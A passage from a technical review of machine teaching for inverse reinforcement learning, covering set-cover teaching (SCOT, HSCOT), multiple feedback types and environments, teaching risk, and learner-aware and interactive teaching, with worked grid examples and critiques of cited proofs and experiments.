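SCOT's theorem assumes error-free demonstrations and a learner that satisfies Brown and Niekum's half-space assumption. Under this assumption, if the teacher took action a in state s, the learner accepts only rewards under which no other action in s is better. Brown and Niekum show that Bayesian IRL satisfies it as the confidence parameter α goes to infinity. So do maximum-likelihood IRL, which uses the same softmax formula without a prior, and policy matching, which looks for the reward whose policy best reproduces the demonstrated actions. The theorem doesn't cover Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin learner, because it matches total feature counts and doesn't check each choice separately.

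The argument has a gap even for the learners it covers. SCOT's inequalities assume that the teacher's later actions are known, so when a demonstration is a single action, they can exclude rewards that still fit it. For example, SCOT derives both of the grid's inequalities from the single move down from the top right, but a preference for white cells would also explain that move.

The size of the gap depends on how the learner picks a reward. Suppose all directions of the weight vector are equally likely before the demonstration and α is very large. Rewards inside the class, 6% of all directions, give the move a likelihood of 1. Rewards with w₀ > 0 and w₁ < w₀, 37.5% of directions, give it a likelihood of 1/3, because moving down and bumping into either wall are equally good under them. A learner that picks the most likely reward will be right, but one that draws from its posterior will choose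 a reward in the class only about a third of the time. The full four-step demonstration closes the gap because it rules out every positive w₀.

SCOT can also select more demonstrations than the teacher needs. Supplying every inequality is one way to get zero loss (apart from the ties discussed earlier), but a particular learner might pick good weights from fewer demonstrations. A teacher who tolerates some loss may need fewer still, but SCOT doesn't use a tolerance ε above zero. Because SCOT covers every inequality, though, the teacher doesn't have to predict which reward the learner will pick from the class.

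### Volume against set cover on random grids

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of cell and γ = 0.95, and averaged the results. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. They removed the stopping threshold from Cakmak and Lopes's method, so it ran until no further demonstration reduced the estimated volume. The learner was Bayesian IRL with α = 100, which returned the most likely reward it found.

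| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
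| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.00 |

The best volume run took nearly three hours per grid, while SCOT took about a second. The volume method always stopped too early, though less so with more samples, as one would expect if its estimate kept falling to zero. By the H(3) bound, SCOT's 17.16 pairs imply that the smallest set supplying every inequality on SCOT's list averages at least 9.4 pairs, but even the best volume run stopped at 8.45.

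Because the methods showed different numbers of pairs, we can't tell from the table whether the volume method also chose worse pairs. The last row is a fairer test of SCOT's choices, because the learner received about as many pairs as with SCOT, but drawn at random from the optimal policy. It took the wrong action in 10.1% of states, against 0.7% with SCOT, but its policy loss was only 0.015. So random demonstrations were enough to teach the choices that mattered most in these grids. SCOT's advantage was in teaching the rest, which reduced policy loss by much less than the comparison with the volume method suggests.

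The linear program in the third step accounts for much of the reduction in how many demonstrations SCOT needs. Without it, SCOT demonstrated an average of 66.74 pairs in a world of 81 cells, with practically the same loss. But redundant demonstrations are useful when some may be false, because a minimal set has nothing to check them against.

Brown and Niekum then tested the volume method under easier conditions, using 6 × 6 grids, six-step trajectories and a deterministic teacher so that ties could not cause errors. With 10 or more features, the method still chose too few demonstrations, even with a million samples. As they added features, SCOT's teaching sets grew, while the volume method's levelled off and even shrank slightly. Volume estimation is therefore a separate problem from ties.

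### Measuring how hard a task is to teach

The theory of teaching has long measured how hard a concept is to teach by the smallest number of examples that is sufficient, called the "teaching dimension". *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) extended this measure to MDPs, for a teacher who can switch between policies to demonstrate different parts of the environment. Brown and Niekum propose measuring difficulty for IRL by the size of SCOT's teaching set, which is quick to compute, and suggest ranking the field's standard test problems by it. The size depends on both the environment and the reward. For example, the six-cell grid has a teaching set of size 1 with reward weights of (−1, −4) and size 2 with (−1, −1.5).

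They also use it to judge active learners, whose queries should be less efficient than a well-informed teacher's choices. Until then nobody had measured by how much. SCOT can't itself serve as an active learner, because it needs the optimal policy from the start. The experiment used 100 random 10 × 10 grids with ten types of cell, and each query produced an optimal trajectory of 20 steps. After every query, Bayesian IRL found the most probable reward, and Brown and Niekum measured the loss of the resulting policy. They tested three strategies:

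- Max Entropy asks about the state where the learner is least sure which action is best.
- Max Infogain asks for the trajectory that it expects to change the posterior most.
- Max VaR asks about the state where the action that currently looks best could turn out most costly. It measures the cost by the 95th percentile of policy loss over the posterior ("value at risk").

The three strategies performed about equally well for the first few queries. Later, Max Entropy did no better than random queries, as earlier work had also found in complex domains. Max Infogain and Max VaR continued to do better, and Max VaR came close to SCOT's sequence. This suggests that better query strategies could improve little on these results on grids of this kind. The two successful strategies come from earlier papers that Niekum co-wrote, one of them with Brown, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

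Brown and Niekum describe SCOT's result as a lower bound on the number of queries, though they also call it an approximation, which is more accurate. A greedy teaching set may be larger than the smallest one, so an active learner could need fewer queries than SCOT. Dividing SCOT's number by H(d) gives a true lower bound on the number of demonstrations that supply every inequality. A trajectory of 20 steps with three alternatives at each step can supply up to 60 inequalities, and H(60) is about 4.7, so the guaranteed bound could be as low as about a fifth of SCOT's number. SCOT also orders its demonstrations by the number of inequalities they supply, which is not guaranteed to reduce policy loss fastest. A strategy that matches SCOT's curve therefore performs about as well as a good teacher, but not necessarily as well as the best one.

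## Teaching with several kinds of feedback and in several environments

A learner can have the right policy in one environment and still have the wrong weights for another. In the six-cell grid, weights of (−1, −3) and (−1, −4) lead to the same behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour when a longer detour of five white cells raises the threshold from 2.539 to 3.786. If the teacher has the second set of weights and the learner has inferred the first, the learner takes the short cut in the changed environment and loses 0.19. More demonstrations in the six-cell grid would not have prevented this, because the demonstration from the top right already supplies every inequality that the policy implies there. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same weakness in existing IRL methods, which can fail after slight changes in the dynamics even when they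 have abundant data from a single environment.

### What an environment can reveal

Φ(ξ) denotes the discounted feature totals along a trajectory ξ. A teacher who prefers ξ to ξ′ tells the learner that w·(Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0. This inequality does not constrain the component of w perpendicular to Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′). The environment's transitions determine which trajectories are possible, and so which feature differences a learner can observe.

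Larian and colleagues prove a theorem about this limit for two environments, M₁ and M₂, with the same features and the same true weights w\*. Let V₁ be the span of all feature differences between trajectories in M₁, and define V₂ likewise for M₂. If V₂ contains a direction that V₁ lacks, then some weights fit every signal a teacher could give in M₁ but contradict a signal from M₂. They construct such weights by adding εu to w\*, where u is a vector perpendicular to everything in V₁ but not to everything in V₂. This changes no preference in M₁, because u·ΔΦ is zero for every feature difference ΔΦ there, but it reverses a preference in M₂ if ε has the right sign and a large enough magnitude.

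Removing the exit from the six-cell grid, so that the top left becomes an ordinary white cell, gives a simple example. Every path then goes on forever, and its white and grey counts add up to 10. If one path has a higher white count than another, its grey count is lower by the same amount, so every feature difference is a multiple of (1, −1), and u is (1, 1). Adding 2 to both weights turns (−1, −4) into (1, −2), and no signal in the endless grid can distinguish the two sets of weights. Once the exit is back, an agent with weights of (1, −2) never uses it, because white cells now give a positive reward. Starting from the top right, the agent loses 5.90 by the teacher's weights.

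Larian and colleagues give an example with two small grids of white and grey cells that have the same reward but different layouts and terminal cells. The rewards that fit all optimal demonstrations in the first grid are a strict subset of those that do so in the second. A reward taught in the first grid therefore also works in the second, but one taught only in the second may fail in the first.

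This effect is real, but it isn't an instance of the theorem, whose condition fails here because V₁ and V₂ are equal. Larian and colleagues draw two inequalities with different boundaries for each grid, and two such inequalities are enough to span the plane of possible weights. The grids differ in how much optimal behaviour reveals about the weights. Other kinds of signal can remedy that, but no signal can reveal a direction outside the span. The effect seems to be common. In 200 randomly generated layouts of six cells, the demonstrations sometimes left only a thin wedge of possible rewards and sometimes left a much larger region. The larger regions typically occurred in layouts with more grey cells.

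*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines how much ambiguity about an agent's rewards we can remove by observing it in more environments, when each state has its own reward. For example, an agent that always takes the shortest path to a cell x may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a cell y on the way. Watching the agent after moving the walls distinguishes the two explanations. Another maze shows how the values compare, since the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

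Some ambiguity remains wherever the walls are placed. In Amin and Singh's environments, which never end, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes behaviour. In the six-cell grid, adding a constant can change behaviour because the agent collects no reward after it exits. An experimenter who can set the transitions freely can learn everything else about the rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until the experimenter knows which states are best and worst. For each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed.

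Few experimenters have that much control. When Amin and Singh let the experimenter change a 10 × 10 grid only by placing walls, the best result from a single maze still left an error above 5 in some cell's reward, when the largest reward was 10. Varying the dynamics doesn't always help either. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that experts acting under different transitions or discount factors can sometimes identify the reward up to a constant, but that no number of experts is enough when the MDP contains exogenous variables, which the agent's actions don't affect. The reward inferred in that case may still be good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment.

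### Four signals, one kind of inequality

Demonstrations are only one way to convey a preference. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice c\* from a set of options C, where each option c corresponds to a trajectory ψ(c). The probability of the choice is

exp(β·r(ψ(c\*))) / Σ_c exp(β·r(ψ(c))),

where r is a trajectory's total reward and β expresses how rational the teacher is, much as α did in Bayesian IRL. As β goes to infinity, only the best options keep any probability, and the formula reduces to r(ψ(c\*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C. With a linear reward, each of these is a half-space constraint, w·(Φ(ψ(c\*)) − Φ(ψ(c))) ≥ 0.

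An emergency stop shows why the options need to be stated explicitly. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between doing nothing, which corresponds to the path the robot was going to take, and stopping the robot, which corresponds to staying in the same place for the remaining time. For corrections, they consider every way a person could have pushed the robot. Larian and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the corrected path with the original one.

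The table shows one signal of each kind from a perfectly rational teacher with weights (−1, −4). All paths start in the top right of the six-cell grid.

| Signal | What the teacher does | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | walks the detour | w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
| Correction | redirects a robot from the short cut to the detour | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
| Comparison | prefers the short cut to a detour with three bumps into a wall | w₁ ≥ 4.317w₀ |
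| Emergency stop | halts a robot that would enter the grey cell and stay there | w₁ ≤ w₀ |

The stop reveals little because standing still is also penalised. A robot that stands on a white cell forever gets −10, while one that takes the short cut gets −5.41, so the teacher would let it carry on. Jeon and colleagues' formula can also use the decision not to stop the robot, which implies w₁ ≥ 9.1w₀, but Larian and colleagues count only actual stops.

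They call the set of weights that satisfies all the inequalities from a dataset the dataset's generalised behavioural equivalence class. The dataset can include several kinds of feedback and come from several environments.

### Five queries and unlimited queries

Larian and colleagues used the first of their two grids to compare the four signals by the volume of the feasible set each left. With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest volume, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest volume, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

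A demonstration contrasts the chosen action with every alternative at every step, so the four-step path from the top right makes 12 contrasts, while each of the other signals makes one. But all demonstrations come from optimal behaviour, so once they have supplied every constraint that defines the optimal policy's class, more of them add nothing. In the six-cell grid, one well-chosen demonstration reaches that limit, with 6% of directions still not ruled out.

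Comparisons can also rank paths that no good teacher would take. Suppose the teacher compares the short cut, which returns −5.41, with detours that include bumps into a wall. A detour with two bumps returns −5.22, so the teacher prefers it, which implies w₁ ≤ 3.786w₀. A detour with three bumps returns −5.70, so the teacher prefers the short cut, which implies w₁ ≥ 4.317w₀. These two answers leave only 0.5% of weight directions possible, and comparisons of longer paths can narrow the range arbitrarily. The extra precision doesn't change behaviour in the six-cell grid, but in the grid with the longer detour, a learner with any weights strictly inside this range takes the right route. Comparisons in one environment can therefore substitute for a second environment, as long as the feature differences in the first span the whole space.

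Two comparisons thus beat any number of demonstrations here. The five-query result differs because Larian and colleagues drew their queries at random, whereas a teacher can choose them. Their ranking describes an average query of each kind, so it is a weak guide to what a good teacher should use. The ranking also changes only beyond the budgets they tested. Over 100 random sets at each of eight budgets from 1 to 20 queries, demonstrations left the smallest average volume at every budget, and comparisons came close only from about 15 queries.

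Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method, in which the learner asked for whichever kind of feedback it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. They also note that kinds of feedback can require different amounts of resources, such as human time. Larian and colleagues count every signal as one query, which favours demonstrations if a demonstration takes longer to give than a comparison.

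### What the strict inequalities assume

Larian and colleagues state in three propositions that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller volume than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. Most of the argument is that each of the other signals amounts to a comparison of two trajectories, so a complete set of comparisons contains its inequalities. Exact ties are an exception, because the comparison set includes only strict preferences. As printed, the definitions for corrections and stops cover all pairs of trajectories, including pairs that the teacher ranks the other way round, so the true weights would generally violate the resulting inequalities. The argument works only if the definitions are restricted to pairs in which the teacher prefers the corrected or halted path.

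To prove "strictly smaller" rather than just "no larger", Larian and colleagues add an assumption in their appendix. For each of the other signals, there must be some true preference between two trajectories that the signal's inequalities don't imply, and the weights that violate this preference must make up a positive share of the signal's feasible set. This is very close to assuming the result. The assumption holds for demonstrations in the six-cell grid, where they don't rule out w₁ ≥ 4.317w₀, but fails in the endless grid, where a single demonstration from the grey cell and a complete set of comparisons both give only w₁ ≤ w₀. For corrections, the environment must also have at least two starting states, because a corrected path always starts where the original did. The propositions don't rank the other three signals against each other, and the evidence for their order comes from one small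 grid.

### Environments first, then signals

Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), Larian and colleagues' algorithm, extends SCOT, the greedy set-cover method for demonstrations in one environment. The teacher knows the true weights and the transitions of a set of training environments. HSCOT lists the candidate signals in each environment, works out the inequalities that each one supplies, and pools them with duplicates removed. It then runs a greedy cover twice:

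1. Select the environment that can supply the most inequalities still missing from the pool, and repeat until the selected environments can supply them all.
2. Using only signals from those environments, select the one that supplies the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

The order reflects how HSCOT measures teaching effort, first by the number of environments and then by the number of signals. This makes sense if setting up a new environment takes a lot of work, though a teacher restricted to few environments may need more signals.

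SCOT removes inequalities that follow from others, but HSCOT, as described in its paper, removes only duplicates. If the training environments were the six-cell grid and the grid with the longer detour, and the signals were demonstrations, the pool would contain both w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ and w₁ ≤ 3.786w₀. The second inequality implies the first when w₀ ≤ 0, so the grid with the longer detour would be enough, but HSCOT would select both grids.

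### Results on 100 small worlds

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 grid worlds of 6 × 6 cells and 50 "lava" grids, in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Environments of the same kind shared a reward but differed in layout. The lava reward had four hand-made features: distance to the goal (−1), being on lava (−8), being next to lava (−2) and a penalty for each step (−0.05). In each domain, they taught on 40 environments, held out the other 10, and repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds. The learner was Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same number of signals at random from all the training environments.

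On the held-out grid worlds, policies learned from HSCOT's signals had zero regret (average policy loss) with every kind of signal. On the lava grids, Larian and colleagues report regret near zero. Uniform teaching led to higher regret in every case. However, the appendix maps of all 50 lava grids show a mean regret of 0.000 for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons but 0.188 for emergency stops, which had high regret in several training environments.

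HSCOT also supplied all the inequalities in the pool, while uniform teaching supplied only a small fraction. This is weak evidence for HSCOT, because the algorithm stops only when it has supplied them all. Larian and colleagues define the pool as covering all kinds of signal, yet they report complete coverage from demonstrations alone, which their first proposition seems to rule out. Presumably the pool in each test covered only the kinds of signal available in that test.

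The table gives the average number of environments that each method used.

| Signal | Grid worlds: HSCOT | Grid worlds: uniform | Lava: HSCOT | Lava: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The differences are mostly small. If the baseline was equally likely to draw each environment, its use of 5.2 environments implies a budget of only five or six demonstrations. With so few signals, the choice of which ones the learner gets matters a great deal. In the lava grids, for example, uniform teaching did better with emergency stops than with comparisons, because the stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

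Larian and colleagues conclude that choosing the environments well is critical, but their experiment can't establish this, because HSCOT chooses both the environments and the signals carefully and the baseline chooses neither carefully. Testing a teacher that picks environments at random and then chooses the best signals within them would separate the two effects.

The tests are also favourable to HSCOT because the worlds are small and deterministic, the features are given, and the held-out environments come from the same generator as the training ones. Larian and colleagues name continuous domains and noisy human feedback as future work. *Mavrl* (2026) makes more progress on the learner's side by fitting a separate probability model to each kind of feedback and inferring one reward from all of them. On discrete and continuous control tasks, this did better than learning from a single kind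 of feedback, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment. But it does not choose which signals the learner receives.

HSCOT's teacher also never makes a mistake. The learner treats every answer as a hard constraint, so a single comparison reversed by accident or by an attack on the comparison data excludes the true weights, and no number of correct answers can restore them.

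## Teaching a learner who differs from the teacher or cannot be observed

SCOT and HSCOT can plan a whole lesson in advance because they assume that the learner sees the same features as the teacher, is free to follow whatever reward it infers, and turns each signal into inequalities that it never forgets. Real learners often break these assumptions. A robot may lack the sensor to detect a hazard, a person may refuse to do what a demonstration shows, and either may learn gradually, in ways the teacher can't see.

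### A learner that cannot see the hazard

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that perceives different features from the teacher. The true reward of a state is w\*·φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1, but the learner observes only Aφ(s), where the matrix A is its "worldview". Any vector v with Av = 0 is a difference in features that the learner cannot detect. The teaching risk is the most that the true reward can change per unit of undetectable difference:

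ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

The risk is 0 if the learner sees everything that affects the reward and 1 if it sees nothing that does.

Suppose a learner in the six-cell grid can perceive white cells but not the grey one, so A = (1, 0). The learner cannot give the grey cell a value of its own. If the teacher's weights are (−1, −4), which have length √17, the teaching risk is 4/√17, or about 0.97.

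The teacher's detour from the top right has feature counts of (4.095, 0), but the learner sees only the white count, 4.095. No nonzero weight on white cells makes the detour optimal. If the weight is positive, the best policy is to stay on white cells forever, with counts of (10, 0), and if it is negative, the best policy is to walk into the grey cell and stay there, with counts of (1, 9). When no single policy matches the expert, Abbeel and Ng's method mixes the policies on its list. A learner that stays on white in 34% of episodes and sits in the grey cell in the other 66% has an average white count of 4.095, so as far as it can tell, it has matched the teacher. Its grey count is 5.905, which loses it 23.6 by the teacher's weights.

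Haug and colleagues bound this kind of loss. If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts to within ε in its own worldview, then

|w\*·(μ_T − μ_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*)·diam,

where μ_T and μ_L are the teacher's and learner's true feature counts, and diam is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. The number σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a vector perpendicular to everything it hides. The proof splits μ_T − μ_L into a visible part, whose length is at most ε/σ(A), and a hidden part, whose length is at most diam and which costs at most ρ per unit. In the grid, ε is 0 and diam is 12.7, so the bound is 50.9 in the teacher's original units, about twice the loss of 23.6.

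A learner that sees only the grey cell has a teaching risk of 0.24. It could match the detour's grey count of zero by wandering on white cells forever. The hidden difference still has length 5.905, but it lowers the reward by only 5.9.

Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever the risk is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. Their proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary, but in a finite MDP this set is a polytope, which has corners. The learner that sees only grey is a counterexample, since the detour is optimal if grey has a weight of −1.

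With a mismatch like this, the optimal policy may not be the best one to demonstrate. If the teacher demonstrates a policy with a white count of c, a learner that matches it can have a grey count of at most 10 − c, so its return is at least −c − 4(10 − c) = 3c − 40. This guarantee is best when c is as large as possible, so the teacher should demonstrate an agent that stays on white cells forever. The learner then returns −10, whereas a learner shown the detour could return −27.7. Haug and colleagues give a similar example with a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right. A learner that sees only the middle cell can't tell a demonstrator heading for the right-hand end from one heading for the left, so the teacher limits the learner's possible loss by staying near the middle. Both examples assume that the learner doesn't consider why the teacher chose the demonstration.

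A better remedy is to change what the learner sees. The teacher can add a feature to the learner's worldview by installing a sensor in a robot or pointing out something a person had overlooked. Haug and colleagues assume a fixed list of teachable features, because otherwise the teacher could teach w\* itself. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds whichever feature reduces the teaching risk most, lets the learner train on demonstrations, and repeats. They tested it on 100 random grids with 100 features each. The learner initially saw only some combinations of these features. TRGREEDY did significantly better than adding random features. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner with every candidate feature, which is much slower and requires the teacher to know the learning algorithm.

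In another test with random worldviews, the learners' performance varied less as the risk fell. Many learners with a high risk still did well, particularly with little discounting, because they then only needed to find a good region eventually. The teaching risk is therefore more useful for identifying possible failures than for predicting actual ones. To compute it, the teacher must also know exactly what the learner can't see.

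### A learner with its own constraints

In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) consider a learner with its own preferences or limits, such as a vegetarian watching a robot demonstrate how to roast a chicken. In the simplest version of their model, the learner picks, from the policies that its preferences and limits allow, the one whose feature counts are closest to those of the demonstration.

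The closest permitted policy can be a very bad one. Suppose stars are worth 1 each and pluses 0.9, and an agent can collect a discounted total of up to 10 objects. The optimal policy collects only stars, so the teacher demonstrates 10 stars and 0 pluses, or (10, 0). If the learner refuses to go near the stars, it can choose any counts (0, p) with p between 0 and 10. Their distance from the demonstration is √(100 + p²), which is smallest at p = 0. The learner therefore collects nothing, although it could have earned 9 from pluses.

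A "learner-aware" teacher finds and demonstrates the best policy that the learner's constraints allow. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that this never does worse than demonstrating the optimal policy. This is true almost by definition, because the constraints also allow the policy the learner would otherwise choose. To measure how much better it does, they tested it on ten random 10 × 10 grids with two stars, two pluses and two dots worth 0.2 each. Green distractors lay on or next to the stars, and yellow ones lay one or two cells from the pluses. The constraints were soft here, so a learner could violate them but would incur a penalty.

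| What the learner avoids | Reward, teacher ignores constraints | Reward, learner-aware teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Cells within 1 of green | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Cells within 2 of green, and yellow cells | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| The same, and cells within 1 of yellow | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| The same, and cells within 2 of yellow | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The 7.20 in the second row is what a learner would earn by collecting pluses instead of stars (0.9 times 8.00). The teacher that ignored the constraints taught such a learner practically nothing, because its demonstrations contained no information about pluses. The learner-aware teacher has to solve a non-convex optimisation problem and may settle on a suboptimal lesson, so the lower rows may understate what is possible.

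If the teacher doesn't know the learner's constraints, it can discover them by watching how the learner responds. The permitted feature counts form a convex set, and the learner picks the point in it nearest to the demonstration. This means that no permitted point lies beyond the learner's choice in the direction of the demonstration, where the boundary is the plane through that choice perpendicular to the line joining the two points. Each response therefore gives the teacher a half-space constraint on what the learner can do, just as demonstrations give the learner constraints on the reward. In the example with stars and pluses, a response of (0, 0) to a demonstration of (10, 0) shows that the learner will collect no stars. The teacher then demonstrates (0, 10), which the learner can match.

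Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy within ε of the best permitted one, although the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of reward features. They also propose a line search, in which the teacher each time aims a little further in the direction of the true reward than the learner's current policy. In their experiments, both methods soon performed nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints. But the theory assumes that the teacher observes the learner's feature counts exactly.

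### A learner that changes a little with each lesson

A learner that updates step by step may respond differently to the same demonstration at different times, so the order of the lessons matters. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, teach a maximum-entropy learner that processes one demonstration at a time. If its reward is linear, its parameters λ are the feature weights. After a demonstration ξ that starts in state s, it updates them to

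λ_new = λ − ηg, where g = μ_L(s) − μ(ξ).

Here η is the learning rate, μ_L(s) gives the feature counts that the learner's current policy would collect from s, and μ(ξ) gives the demonstration's feature counts. The weights therefore change in the same way as in Ziebart and colleagues' method.

Kamalaruban and colleagues first consider an "omniscient" teacher, which knows the learner's current parameters and update rule. It also has target parameters λ\*, under which the learner's policy would be about as good as its own. For every demonstration it could give, it calculates where the learner would end up, and it picks the one that leaves the learner closest to λ\*. This amounts to minimising

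η²|g|² − 2ηg·(λ − λ\*).

The first term penalises an update that overshoots the target, and the second favours one that points towards it. If the learner is 2 away from λ\*, an update of 1 in the right direction leaves it 1 away, but an update of 5 takes it 3 past the target.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to bring the learner's return within ε of the teacher's grows only as log(1/ε). If every demonstration closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap, 66 of them reduce it to a thousandth of its original size. The theorem requires that the learner can represent a good enough reward and that the teacher always has a demonstration whose update points almost exactly at λ\*. For the second condition to hold with eight features between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1, ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the error in the update must be below 10⁻¹⁸.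 Demonstrations that follow the teacher's policy in a fixed environment are very unlikely to meet that bound, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

The paper also presents a "blackbox" teacher, which doesn't know how the learner updates its policy and uses tests to estimate that policy. The teacher chooses the demonstration whose reward differs most from the learner's expected reward from the same starting point.

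The experiments used a driving simulator with 40 short roads of eight types. The teacher's reward included penalties of 10 for hitting a pedestrian, 5 for a car, 1 for a stone and 0.5 for driving on grass. The learner had already trained on roads with cars and stones, and had to learn to avoid grass, keep away from pedestrians and stay out of a carpool lane. The omniscient teacher brought the learner's parameters to the target fastest. The blackbox teacher was slower, but much faster than one that chose demonstrations at random. On the carpool roads, the learner's return approached the teacher's faster with the blackbox teacher than with the omniscient one. The blackbox teacher mostly chose roads that taught the missing skills, without being instructed to. However, after every five demonstrations it tested the learner five times on each road, a total of 200 test drives.

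The blackbox teacher failed when the learner couldn't represent the task. In one version, driving in the carpool lane earned a reward, or a penalty if police were present. A linear reward can't express this, because the effect of one feature depends on another. Because the learner did worst on these roads, the teacher kept demonstrating them, to no effect, and neglected the others. Its learner ended up worse overall than one that received random demonstrations. When Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a reward with a squared term, which includes products of features, the problem disappeared.

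### Choosing lessons by difficulty, with one test per round

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, choose the next demonstration by its difficulty. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, explain the method for environments without randomness. The difficulty of a demonstration under a policy is 1 divided by the probability that the policy would take all the demonstrated actions. The teacher picks the demonstration with the highest ratio of the learner's difficulty to its own:

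ratio = Π π\*(a|s) / π_L(a|s),

where the product runs over the demonstrated steps, and π\* and π_L give the probabilities of an action under the teacher's and learner's policies. Suppose the teacher always takes the demonstrated actions. On one road the learner has a 90% chance of acting correctly at each of ten steps, so the ratio is 1/0.9¹⁰, or 2.9. On another it acts correctly everywhere except at one step, where its chance is 10%, so the ratio is 10 and the teacher demonstrates that road. The rule ignores how much each mistake costs. An unlikely action that saves half a point counts as much as an equally unlikely one that avoids a pedestrian.

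Zayanov and colleagues report that Yengera and colleagues found this method performed about as well as the blackbox teacher in the driving simulator, while SCOT did no better than random demonstrations. SCOT assumes that the learner stores inequalities. A learner that instead changes a little after each demonstration may need to see the same kind of lesson several times.

Zayanov and colleagues reduce the teacher's information further, to one trajectory from the learner in each round. The teacher chooses where the trajectory starts, uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the learner's current policy from it, and then picks a demonstration by the difficulty ratio. To choose the starting point, the teacher uses a version of the value-at-risk strategy that did well among Brown and Niekum's active learners. It requests a trajectory on the road where its estimate of the learner could be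 most wrong.

Each lesson changes the learner's policy, so old trajectories become out of date. When Zayanov and colleagues' algorithm, TLimF, chooses the question, it gives each trajectory 0.4 times the weight of the next one. When it updates its estimate of the policy, it starts from the previous estimate and uses only the newest trajectory. The table gives the average number of rounds until the learner's policy loss fell below each of three thresholds.

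| Teacher | Loss below 2 | Loss below 1 | Loss below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Standard methods, all trajectories weighted equally | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| TLimF's inference, random questions | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| TLimF | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Difficulty ratio, learner's policy known | 5 | 11 | 27 |

The teacher that treated all trajectories as evidence about one fixed policy reached these thresholds more slowly than the teacher that ignored the learner. Good questions helped most early on. By the strictest threshold, they had saved only three of 49 rounds, and knowing the learner's policy would have saved another 19.

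The learner in these tests did behavioural cloning. It scored each action by the features of the next cell and adjusted the scores to make the demonstrated actions more likely, without planning ahead. TLimF models the learner as a planner, so the results suggest that TLimF can work despite some error in its model of the learner. They don't show how well it would teach a learner that infers a reward and plans with it. Zayanov and colleagues have no proof that TLimF converges.

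### One lesson for a whole class

In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes and Melo (2019) ask when several learners can share a demonstration. In their model, the learners should all learn the same reward, but their actions may have different effects. For example, suppose one option leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and another leads in two moves to a place that gives a reward of 2 per step. The second option always works for learner A, but its first move works for learner B only with probability p, and otherwise B stays where it is.

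With γ = 0.9, the larger reward is worth 16.2 to A, and the smaller one is worth 9 to either learner. If p is 0.05, the larger reward is worth only 5.6 to B, so the two should choose differently. A demonstration of A's choice would cost B 3.4, and a demonstration of B's choice would cost A 7.2. Leaving the choice out doesn't help, because neither learner would find out how the two places compare. The learners should choose alike once p exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, or 0.11. (Lopes and Melo's formula gives 0.14, because it leaves out a step of discounting.)

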